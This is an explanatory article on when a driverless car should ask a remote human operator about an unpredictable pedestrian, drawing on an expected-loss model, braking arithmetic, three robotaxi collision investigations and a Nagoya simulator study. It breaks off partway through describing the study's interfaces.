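# When a driverless car should ask a remote human for help with an unpredictable pedestrian

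## The choice between acting, waiting and asking

A driverless car has stopped at a crossing without signals, and a woman is standing at the kerb. If the car's software cannot determine whether she means to cross, the car can drive on, wait, or ask a person at a remote desk. Robotaxi companies already staff such desks, sometimes far from the cars. After a Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the Waymo employee who contacted 911 was in Novi, Michigan, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

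The automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive the car. A remote operator is a person away from the vehicle who answers its requests or drives it, and a handover passes a decision, or control, from the ADS to a person. The request policy is the rule the ADS uses to decide whether and when to ask. A car that never asks will sometimes wait at a crossing for no reason or go when it should not have, while one that asks about everyone at every kerb needs a human driver almost full time. Most published studies test only the vehicle, the operator or the pedestrian, so it matters which of them a given result concerns.

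### Why she is hard to predict

No sensor measures the woman's crossing intention (whether she means to step into the road), so the ADS has to infer it from where she stands, how she moves and where she looks. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, surveyed research on crossing behaviour that goes back to the early 1950s. The older studies observed people in front of human drivers, so they are evidence about pedestrians in general and only indirectly about pedestrians facing an empty driver's seat.

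Many factors affect a pedestrian's decision to cross. People in groups accept shorter gaps between cars and pay less attention to traffic. Older people wait for longer gaps and study the road for longer, while younger people vary more. People who are already walking are more willing to cross than people standing still. Pedestrians judge a car's distance better than its speed, and children and the elderly judge speed worst. Culture also matters, though perhaps less than one might expect. In one comparison that Rasouli and Tsotsos cite, Germans accepted gaps of 2 to 7 seconds and Indians gaps of 2 to 8. The spread within each group is far larger than the difference between them, so knowing which city a pedestrian lives in does little to predict whether they will accept a four-second gap.

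Rasouli and Tsotsos note that observers often have difficulty telling from video whether a pedestrian noticed the car, so some research teams ask pedestrians after they have crossed. A remote operator also has to judge from video, but she can't ask the pedestrian and has less time than a researcher, who can replay the recording. Her answer is a second estimate of the pedestrian's state of mind, after the car's own, and it will sometimes be wrong.

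Occlusion is a separate problem because the ADS may not have detected a pedestrian at all. The child in Santa Monica stepped into the street from behind an SUV, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. An operator looking through the car's own cameras might recognise a school at drop-off time and expect children, but she could not see behind the SUV either.

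The car may also affect what the pedestrian does. Some studies in the 2018 survey suggest that drivers are more likely to slow down and yield when a pedestrian makes eye contact with them, but a driverless car has no driver to look at, as the City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* points out to residents. The pedestrian might therefore wait for a sign from the car while the car waits for her to move. She might instead be more willing to step out. *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, from the opinion newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that robotaxis always yield, that pedestrians know this, and that fear of being hit no longer keeps them on the pavement. It offers no measurements, but Rasouli and Tsotsos had already raised the possibility that people would step in front of automated cars on purpose to make them stop or change route. If either reaction is common, the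 chance that she crosses depends partly on what the car does, and the habits pedestrians formed around human drivers are an uncertain guide to whether she will cross.

### What a person at a remote desk can do

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). A driverless taxi that serves a fixed area is an example of Level 4. At this level, the automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving within its design conditions, such as a mapped district or a range of weather. It also brings the car to safety when something fails, without relying on a person to step in. "Driving" here means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is on it and planning manoeuvres,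 but not choosing the destination.

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote human gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS still does the driving. The smallest form of help is confirming a fact. In the standard's example, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over; a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The assistant can give more help by supplying a path, such as a new route around unannounced roadworks, which the ADS then follows. The NTSB reports that after the collision in the Santa Monica case, the remote agent similarly gave the stopped car directions to move to the kerb.

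In remote driving, the remote operator performs part or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and acceleration, and has the authority to overrule the ADS. Latency, the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator, delays every movement of the wheel. Parr, Harvey and colleagues, who compared the competing definitions in 2024, observe that latency should affect advice less, because the vehicle carries out the fine control itself. They add that advice may be the wrong tool for situations that need an immediate reaction.

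The terms are less settled than the J3016 standard makes them look. Parr and colleagues show that other authors and a United Nations working document use "remote assistance" for helping passengers or calling a tow truck, and put advice to the vehicle under "remote management". Two companies' counts of remote assistance therefore may not measure the same thing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles amended its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver to match J3016 after companies objected that the draft departed from industry usage (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). It adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

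The question "will she cross?" resembles the one about the bag, since the operator looks and replies while the ADS drives. But a pedestrian may change what she does within seconds, and both of SAE's examples of remote assistance concern things that stay still. The British definitions draw the line more sharply. BSI (2023), from the British Standards Institution, excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, and counts even monitoring the road from afar with a view to such an intervention as remote driving. On that reading, an operator who gives one answer to a stationary car is assisting it, while one who keeps watching the woman, ready to stop the car, is driving it even without steering.

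### What the car does until an answer comes

The answer time runs from the car's request to a usable reply. It includes the wait for a free operator, the time the operator takes to understand the scene, and latency. The car's onboard default is what it does until an answer arrives, or if none does. For a car already stopped at a crossing, the obvious default is to stay stopped. A moving car has a harder problem, because its default has to start working within the few seconds before the car reaches the pedestrian.

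This default is broader than the minimal risk condition, though people sometimes confuse the two. SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 car must be able to reach this state without human help after a system failure or when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. It may stop in its lane, leave the traffic lane first, or return to its depot. SAE counts responses to objects and events, including urgent ones, as routine operation. A car that brakes for the woman and waits is therefore still driving normally, but it enters a minimal risk condition if it abandons the trip.

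In its guidance on remote assistance, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, calls conditions that exceed what the designers built the ADS to handle "triggers" (AVSC, 2023). When one occurs, the car moves to a minimal risk condition and can request help. A hesitant pedestrian doesn't fit this category well. People at crossings are part of ordinary city driving, and a robotaxi that treated each of them as beyond its design would be unsuited to it. A request about a hesitant pedestrian is better understood as something the ADS may send during routine operation, moving to a minimal risk condition only if nothing resolves the stop.

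Stopping gives the operator time. Parr and colleagues describe the minimal risk condition as a bridge between the loss of automated control and the arrival of a person who understands the situation, and they doubt that a remote operator could do anything useful in the first moments after a collision. But a stopped car can also block a lane and delay the people behind it.

### The cost of each choice

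An expected-loss calculation can compare the three options. Suppose the car is stationary and can safely stay so. Let *p* be the probability that the woman steps out if the car goes, *C* the loss from a collision, *W* the loss from waiting and *A* the loss from asking, which covers the operator's time and the delay before the answer comes. The operator judges that a pedestrian will not cross in a fraction *m* of the cases where she will (a miss), and that she will cross in a fraction *f* of the cases where she will not (a false alarm).

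Proceeding costs *pC* on average, and waiting costs *W* whatever she does. If the car asks, it pays *A* in every case and then obeys the answer. With probability *pm* she is going to step out and the operator misses it, so the car goes and the cost is *C*. With probability *p*(1 − *m*) the operator rightly predicts that she will cross, and with probability (1 − *p*)*f* he raises a false alarm; the car waits in both cases and the cost is *W*. In the remaining cases the car goes and nothing happens. The total is

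$$A + pmC + [p(1-m) + (1-p)f]W$$

Now take some invented values: *C* = 1000, *W* = 20, *A* = 2, *m* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.1. A car that could not ask would compare 1000*p* with 20, and would go whenever *p* was below 0.02. For a car that can ask, the third cost is

$$2 + 20p + (0.98p + 0.1 - 0.1p) \times 20 = 4 + 37.6p$$

Asking has a lower expected loss than proceeding when 4 + 37.6*p* < 1000*p*, which means *p* is above 4/962.4, or about 0.004. It has a lower expected loss than waiting when 4 + 37.6*p* < 20, which means *p* is below 16/37.6, or about 0.43. The car should ask when *p* is between those two values. At *p* = 0.1, the expected loss is 100 for proceeding, 20 for waiting and 7.76 for asking.

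The band is wide because the invented operator is cheap and good. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Values | Cost of asking | Asking is cheapest for *p* between |
|---|---|---|
| *A* = 2, *m* = 0.02 | 4 + 37.6*p* | 0.004 and 0.43 |
| *A* = 15, *m* = 0.02 | 17 + 37.6*p* | 0.018 and 0.080 |
| *A* = 2, *m* = 0.2 | 4 + 214*p* | 0.005 and 0.075 |

A higher penalty for asking narrows the band of probabilities in which the car should ask, from both ends. An operator who misses more crossings barely changes the lower end but reduces the upper end from 0.43 to 0.075. The lower end barely changes because, when the pedestrian is very unlikely to step out, the operator seldom has a crossing to miss. The upper end falls because, when she is quite likely to step out, each miss sends the car towards her when waiting would have avoided the collision.

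There is also a price above which asking is never worth it. Asking has its best chance at *p* = *W*/*C*, where going and waiting cost the same, and even there it wins only if

$$A < W(1-m-f)(1-W/C)$$

With the first set of values the limit is about 17.2, and with the worse operator it is about 13.7. If *m* and *f* add up to 1 or more, the limit is zero or below, because such an operator's answers carry no useful information. The delay included in *A* also matters. If the woman would have resolved the situation herself within fifteen seconds and the answer takes fourteen, the car has already waited almost as long as it would have without asking.

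The benefit of asking changes at *p* = 0.02. Below that value, the car would otherwise go, so asking makes it safer. At *p* = 0.01, asking cuts the chance of a collision from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000. Above 0.02, where most of the band lies, the car would otherwise wait, so asking saves time but adds some risk. At *p* = 0.1, 1 in every 500 such requests ends in a collision. This fits a remark by the vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that remote assistance serves to keep cars available for work, not to make them safe. He also holds that frequent calls are a problem of economics, not safety. This is right only if the ADS keeps watching the pedestrian after the operator answers and brakes if she steps out anyway, which the car in the formula does not do.

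### What the rule leaves out

Everything above takes *p* as given, but the rule needs *p* to be well calibrated, meaning that the pedestrian steps out on about 5% of the occasions when the ADS reports a 5% chance. Suppose the ADS reports 0.002 when the true figure is 0.05. The rule tells the car to go, with an expected loss of 50, compared with about 6 for asking. If the error is reversed, the car asks needlessly and loses about 2. Overconfidence is the much worse mistake, and a request policy based on *p* cannot catch it, because the same wrong number that makes the car go also keeps it from asking. In the same AutoVision News article, Koopman worries about the car that fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". Lowering the threshold for asking helps with small errors in *p*, but not when the ADS has mistaken a pedestrian for a signpost.

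The operator's error rates also deserve suspicion. The formula uses the same *m* and *f* for every scene, but the ADS sends the operator its hard cases, and the operator may find many of them hard for the same reasons, such as bad light, a half-hidden body or an undecided pedestrian. Error rates measured on a random sample of pedestrians would probably be too low for these cases.

The scene also changes while the car waits for an answer. The pedestrian may step out, turn away or wave the car on, and an answer of "she will stay" is then out of date. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting, since two more seconds of watching her may bring *p* close to 0 or 1 without a question to the remote human. And if pedestrians respond to the car, standing still may prompt her to cross. A rule that plans over several steps can compare a short wait with a question, but this one covers only a single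 decision.

The last difficulty is choosing a value for *C*. The example treats a collision as only fifty times as bad as a wait, which is far too low if the collision kills someone and the wait delays a passenger by half a minute. With *C* at 100,000 and the other original values unchanged, asking is the best choice only when *p* is between about 0.00004 and 0.008. At a 1% chance that the pedestrian steps out, the car should then wait without asking, because an operator who misses one crossing in fifty is too unreliable to be worth consulting. The right choice therefore depends heavily on *C*, which no instrument can measure and which varies with the severity of the collision, from a touch at walking pace to a death. Whoever sets it is trading delay for passengers and other drivers against injury to a pedestrian who has no part in the decision.

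## Three pedestrian collisions and the time available to ask

At 40 km/h a car covers 11.1 metres a second. If it brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road, it stops in about 10 metres. If it holds its speed for five seconds while a remote operator works out an answer, it covers about 56 metres before it starts to brake. To get the answer in time to stop, the car has to ask about 66 metres from the pedestrian, six seconds before it would reach her, when she may not yet be at the kerb.

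The same sum works at any speed. Let *v* be the car's speed, *a* its deceleration when braking, and *T* the time it would take to reach the pedestrian at its present speed. Stopping takes *v*²/2*a* metres, which the car would otherwise cover in *v*/2*a* seconds. The longest answer time that still leaves room to stop is therefore

$$t_{\max} = T - \frac{v}{2a}$$

At 40 km/h the subtracted term is 0.9 seconds, so if a pedestrian steps out three seconds ahead of the car, the operator has at most 2.1 seconds to answer. The assumed answer time of five seconds is probably optimistic for an operator who was just looking at a different car.

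| Speed | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Distance covered in 5 s | Distance needed to ask and then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.6 m | 14 m | 15 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.6 m | 28 m | 30 m |
| 40 km/h | 10 m | 56 m | 66 m |
| 70 km/h | 32 m | 97 m | 129 m |

Given these distances, asking for help cannot replace braking. A car that keeps its speed while waiting for a reply is in effect proceeding, whatever the operator eventually says.

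A car could still ask while slowing down. If it begins to brake gently, at 2 m/s², when it sends the question, then five seconds later it has covered 31 metres and slowed to 4 km/h. If the operator replies that the woman is waiting for the car to pass, it speeds up again and has lost a few seconds. If no reply comes, it stops within another third of a metre. A car that is already stationary can ask without this time limit.

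### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental ADS, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Unlike a remote operator, the safety driver did not have to wait for a video link. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which uses the car's data to reconstruct its approach.

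| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | stationary, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
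| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the ADS tracked an object at her position until the crash, but it wrongly predicted where she would go. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without those positions, the ADS could not work out a direction of travel, so it either predicted that the object would stay put or gave it the usual goal of its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to continue along the lane, while unknown objects had no goal.

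The software could predict that an object would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber had reason to expect people to cross there, since its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers.

A request policy based on the ADS's own estimate would not have helped, because until 1.5 seconds before impact every prediction put the woman outside the car's path. The system's classification of her was uncertain, but its predictions showed no uncertainty about whether she would cross that could have triggered a request.

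At 1.5 seconds the ADS planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had designed the ADS to delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. The company feared that false alarms would otherwise make the car brake violently. But the ADS did not alert the driver when the delay began.

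When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the set limits could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow full braking just to make a collision less severe, so the ADS sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second pause, the most notorious part of the design, would have gained little on its own, because most of the useful time had passed before the ADS detected an emergency. The pause began about 22 metres before impact. If the car had started braking then, with the deceleration building at the permitted 5 m/s³, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which by the same rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

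The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped short of the woman by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. If the car had asked a remote operator for help at that first detection and the operator had taken five seconds to answer, the reply would have come 0.6 seconds before impact. At 44 mph, no plausible remote operator could have answered in time to save her.

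What the car does by default while it waits for an answer might have saved her, though. By 3.8 seconds before impact, the car had already changed its classification several times and was about 72 metres away. Braking at only 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 67 metres. A rule to slow down and ask when the car keeps reclassifying an object in the road would have worked here even if nobody had answered.

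This rule is easy to propose in hindsight, but classifications may change often in ordinary traffic, and a car that braked each time would annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed needless braking. A sensible version of the rule would apply only to objects on the roadway ahead, and the car would first ease off the accelerator.

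The alert that did sound gave the safety driver a fifth of a second to take over. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and safety culture among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

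It also described humans as very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and described automation complacency, in which people watch a system less carefully because it rarely fails. An operator watching a driverless car from an office would face the same problem, and latency would further delay their response.

Automatic braking could have helped more than a warning to a human. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to be off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk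 clear.

Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom re-created the scenario on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber changed the ADS before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, dropped the one-second pause and braked even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of general safety because Uber tested its changes on the crash that had prompted them. But it does show how much of the failure came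 from software that Uber could have designed differently, without having the car ask a human for help.

### Santa Monica, 2026

The Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica was travelling much more slowly than the Uber car, but it had hardly any warning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the collision using footage from school and vehicle cameras. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, the car dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. The empty car then turned left and drove north at 17 mph past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, went to its front and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it.

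The Waymo car hit her near its front-right headlight. She was coming from its left, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², that reduction takes 0.8 seconds and 4.2 metres. A full stop from 17 mph takes 4.8 metres, so the car needed about 60 centimetres more. The time available for a question was less than zero, so even an operator with no delay could not have helped once she came into view.

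Waymo says that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If the human and the ADS brake equally hard from 17 mph, the human hits her at that speed by starting to brake about 0.35 seconds later than the ADS. That advantage is plausible for a computer that monitors the road continuously. But the 14 mph figure is Waymo's own estimate about its own collision, and small changes in the assumed reaction time change it considerably.

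A larger problem is that the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. A careful parent who knew the street might have been driving more slowly, and a slightly lower speed would have been enough to avoid the collision. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by 289 − 36 = 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car going 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl.

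The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The calculation uses rounded speeds and leaves out the girl's movement, though a slower car would also have given her more time to cross.

Federal investigators are looking at the same question. NHTSA (2026), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28 and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026), the evaluation will cover whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time and kept to the posted limits. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on March 3, 2026, gives no probable cause. Waymo may well be right about the car's reactions, but that would not show that 17 mph was a suitable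 speed.

There was time to ask about speed. Moments earlier the car had been standing outside the school, where a remote operator could have seen the children, the guard and the queue and told it to drive very slowly along the next street. That instruction would have stayed useful for several minutes, unlike a prediction about one pedestrian. But paying a person to recognise a school at half past eight is wasteful when software can do most of this with a map and a clock. A lower speed limit in the car's own software, triggered by school hours or by children near parked cars, would also cover the occasions when the ADS detects no reason to ask for help.

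The car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact, and the remote agent called 911 before sending it to the kerb. By then, the useful questions were whether the child needed help and whether the car could move safely, and the agent could deal with both remotely.

### San Francisco, 2023

A robotaxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, was in a worse collision on October 2, 2023. The main record is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent contributed a technical analysis. Cruise hired both firms and provided the data Exponent relied on, and parts of the published analysis are redacted. But its timings are detailed enough to check some of its conclusions.

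At about 9:29 p.m. a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. Both moved off on green while a woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her to its right, into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car struck her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and the Nissan's driver fled.

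Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Judging by the published speeds, this seems to depend on when the reaction starts. The Cruise car travelled about 23 metres between the two impacts, and it could have stopped from 17.6 mph in about 5 metres by braking at 6 m/s². The ADS therefore had about 2.3 seconds to begin braking from when the Nissan hit her, about half a second from when she came off the Nissan, and only about a tenth of a second from when she landed in the Cruise car's lane.

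Exponent cites response times of two to three seconds for human drivers who meet an unexpected hazard at night, so a reasonable driver could easily have hit the woman too. Slow reactions are a weaker excuse for the ADS, which was already tracking both her and the Nissan. Before the first impact, it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it did not predict that either would enter its own lane, and the car kept accelerating, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. No remote human could have provided that anticipation within 2.3 seconds, but the ADS could have slowed as soon as a crash in the next lane looked likely.

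The events after the second impact were much easier to prevent. The ADS began braking about a quarter of a second before the car hit the woman, which slowed it only to 18.6 mph. By then the front of the car hid all of her from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on, except for a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The tracking data put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

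That mistake determined the car's response. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact of this kind, but the software ranked side impacts as less severe and was designed to respond to them by pulling over in the outermost lane, to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

The car's left front wheel ran over the woman about 0.2 seconds after contact. The car stopped at 1.78 seconds and moved off again at 1.83. It was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the ADS searched for an acceptable place to stop. The car drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph. At 3.8 seconds the traction control activated as her body resisted the motion. At 5.8 seconds the ADS registered a fault because the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The fault triggered an immediate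 stop, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

The ADS did not classify or track the woman at any point after the impact. A fault check on a wheel ended the dragging. Quinn Emanuel reports that Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since the software allowed it to travel up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

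Cruise had remote assistance staff in Arizona, who received the first report of any accident. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not check either account, because one operator declined an interview and the other did not respond.

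If the second operator was watching live and remembered correctly, that view began between 1.83 and 8.8 seconds after the impact, when the car was already moving again. An operator who joined at that point would have had at most seven seconds to understand the scene and order a stop. The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, which was too short for anyone to act.

In notes made before a meeting with NHTSA the next morning, a Cruise employee wrote that the car pulled over because Remote Assistance had classed the event as a minor collision. Cruise considered giving the regulator this explanation, but no human could have made that judgement in the time between the stop and the restart. Exponent's account, that the ADS itself misjudged the impact, fits the timings far better.

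The car's wide-angle left camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. An operator viewing that picture while the car was stationary would have had a good chance of seeing that someone was underneath. The next day, NHTSA asked Cruise whether the ADS or the remote assistant could tell that the woman was trapped, which is the right question to ask about any such system.

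Cruise was also slow to use what its remote staff had noticed. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that the company spoke to them about the event until an internal review more than a week later. Meanwhile, Cruise's communications staff told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, and kept saying so after senior staff had learned otherwise. According to Cruise's statement on the findings, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because of what the department said Cruise had failed to disclose. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce (Koopman, 2024).

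### Staying stopped after a collision

A request for help would have been more useful while the Cruise car stood still after the impact than at any time before it. The car had just hit something, a person might be under it, and keeping it in place would only have blocked some traffic. Exponent writes that a human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

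So after contact, the car should by default stay stopped, ask for help, and move only when a person has established that nobody is under or against the car. Cruise adopted the first part of this after the crash, when its safety recall (NHTSA 23E-086) changed the software to keep the car stopped after a collision like this one.

Any contact should trigger the rule, unless the ADS has good evidence that it touched only another vehicle. Cruise's software already had an emergency stop for severe frontal impacts, but it failed because the software misidentified where the impact had occurred. A rule that depends on locating the impact would fail in the same way. In the Cruise collision, the software had the information a contact rule needs, since it had detected a collision and its collision response treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

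A car that stays put can block an ambulance, and the driver behind may run into it. Some contacts are trivial, such as a slap on the bonnet from an irritated pedestrian, and the collision sensors may occasionally report one that never happened. A remote operator can dismiss most of these cases after looking at the recording and the live cameras, and a minute's delay does little harm. A fire or an approaching train would justify moving the car anyway, but a general preference for clearing the lane would not.

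It is harder to decide when to let the car go after it has hit a person. In Santa Monica the girl had walked to the kerb before the remote agent directed the car there. In San Francisco the rescuers found the woman pinned beneath the car, and moving it even slightly could have injured her further. Exterior cameras may not show the space under a vehicle, so an operator who sees nobody on the screen cannot be sure that space is clear. Unless the operator can see the injured person away from the car, the car should wait until somebody at the scene has looked underneath. Cruise's own support staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive that night, which is a long time to block a lane in central San Francisco but far less harmful than dragging someone another 20 feet.

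## The Nagoya experiment: asking a person only whether a pedestrian will cross

A car that starts slowing for every doubtful pedestrian gives a person time to answer, but it also makes many unnecessary stops. Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, tried to remove those stops without having a person drive. Their car asks the operator whether a particular pedestrian intends to cross, and the ADS uses the answer to decide how to drive.

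They call this cooperative recognition. An ADS recognises the people and objects around the car and what they will probably do, then chooses a manoeuvre, then controls the vehicle. A driver who takes over does so at the control stage, so she has to understand the whole scene before she can act safely. An operator who helps at the recognition stage only has to understand one pedestrian.

The experiment provides evidence about the operator. Eighteen people sat in the driver's seat of a simulator and judged whether computer-generated pedestrians would cross. The experiment did not include all parts of the proposed vehicle system.

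### Missing a crossing or braking for nothing

Kuribayashi and colleagues start from the trade-off between recall and precision, which affects every detector. Recall is the share of pedestrians who cross that the ADS flags in advance, so each miss lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged pedestrians who do cross, so false alarms lower it.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 pedestrians near the kerb will step out. With a cautious threshold, the ADS flags 300 people, including 49 of the 50. Recall is 98%, but precision is only 16%, and the car brakes for 251 people who don't step out. With a less cautious threshold, it flags 60 people, 40 of whom cross. Precision rises to 67%, but the car fails to slow for ten people who step out.

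Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better predictions. Kuribayashi and colleagues ask people for these predictions because people have experience of traffic and an intuitive sense of how others behave. Their reasoning is plausible, although researchers watching recorded crossings often cannot tell whether a pedestrian has noticed the car.

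### What the operator may change

The ADS attaches a likelihood to each thing it recognises. If a pedestrian is clearly going to cross, or clearly not, the ADS acts on its own reading without asking the operator. If the likelihood falls in between, it assumes that she will cross and plans to stop. It then asks the operator whether she will cross, and the operator can change "cross" to "not cross". If the operator doesn't answer, the car slows down.

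A short-range collision-avoidance function stays active throughout. If the operator judges that a pedestrian won't cross and the pedestrian then steps out, the ADS is supposed to detect the danger at close range and brake hard.

This division of labour spares the operator two jobs that people do badly: watching the road continuously for something the car has missed, which was the safety driver's job in Tempe, and reacting at the last moment. But the car asks only about doubtful cases, so the design doesn't help when the ADS confidently but wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay put.

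The operator also cannot make any single encounter safer than the default, because she can only cancel a stop. The safety benefit has to be indirect. If she cancels most of the unnecessary stops, the designers can set a more cautious threshold than passengers would otherwise tolerate.

Kuribayashi and colleagues leave two questions to future work: how to choose which pedestrians to ask about, and how to weigh the operator's answer against the car's own estimate. For example, the car could give the answer less weight when a camera shows that the operator isn't paying attention.

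### Eighteen drivers playing Tetris

The experiment used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Autoware, an open-source ADS. The car drove itself around a 620-metre urban circuit at 40 to 50 km/h. There were no traffic signals where it met the pedestrians. About 50 metres before a pedestrian whose intention was unclear, the car began to brake at 0.25 g, to stop 10 metres short. Six seconds before the braking began, an alarm prompted the operator to judge whether the pedestrian would cross. At 50 km/h the car covers 83 metres in six seconds, so the pedestrian was about 133 metres away when the alarm went off.

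Some of these pedestrians were harmless. A man stood in the road beside a parked car, looking at his phone or facing away, and the right response was to clear him so that the car kept its speed. Others stood at the roadside, visibly intending to cross, and the right response was to do nothing, so the car stopped and they crossed.

The participants, ten men and eight women aged 22 to 55, all held driving licences. Each of them tried four interfaces in varied order:

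- With the plain pedal, the operator pressed the accelerator to override the braking and held it until the car had passed.
- The pedal with display worked in the same way, but a screen also showed what the ADS had recognised, with a red box around the doubtful pedestrian.
- With the button, the operator saw the same screen and switched the prediction between "cross" and "not cross" from the steering wheel.
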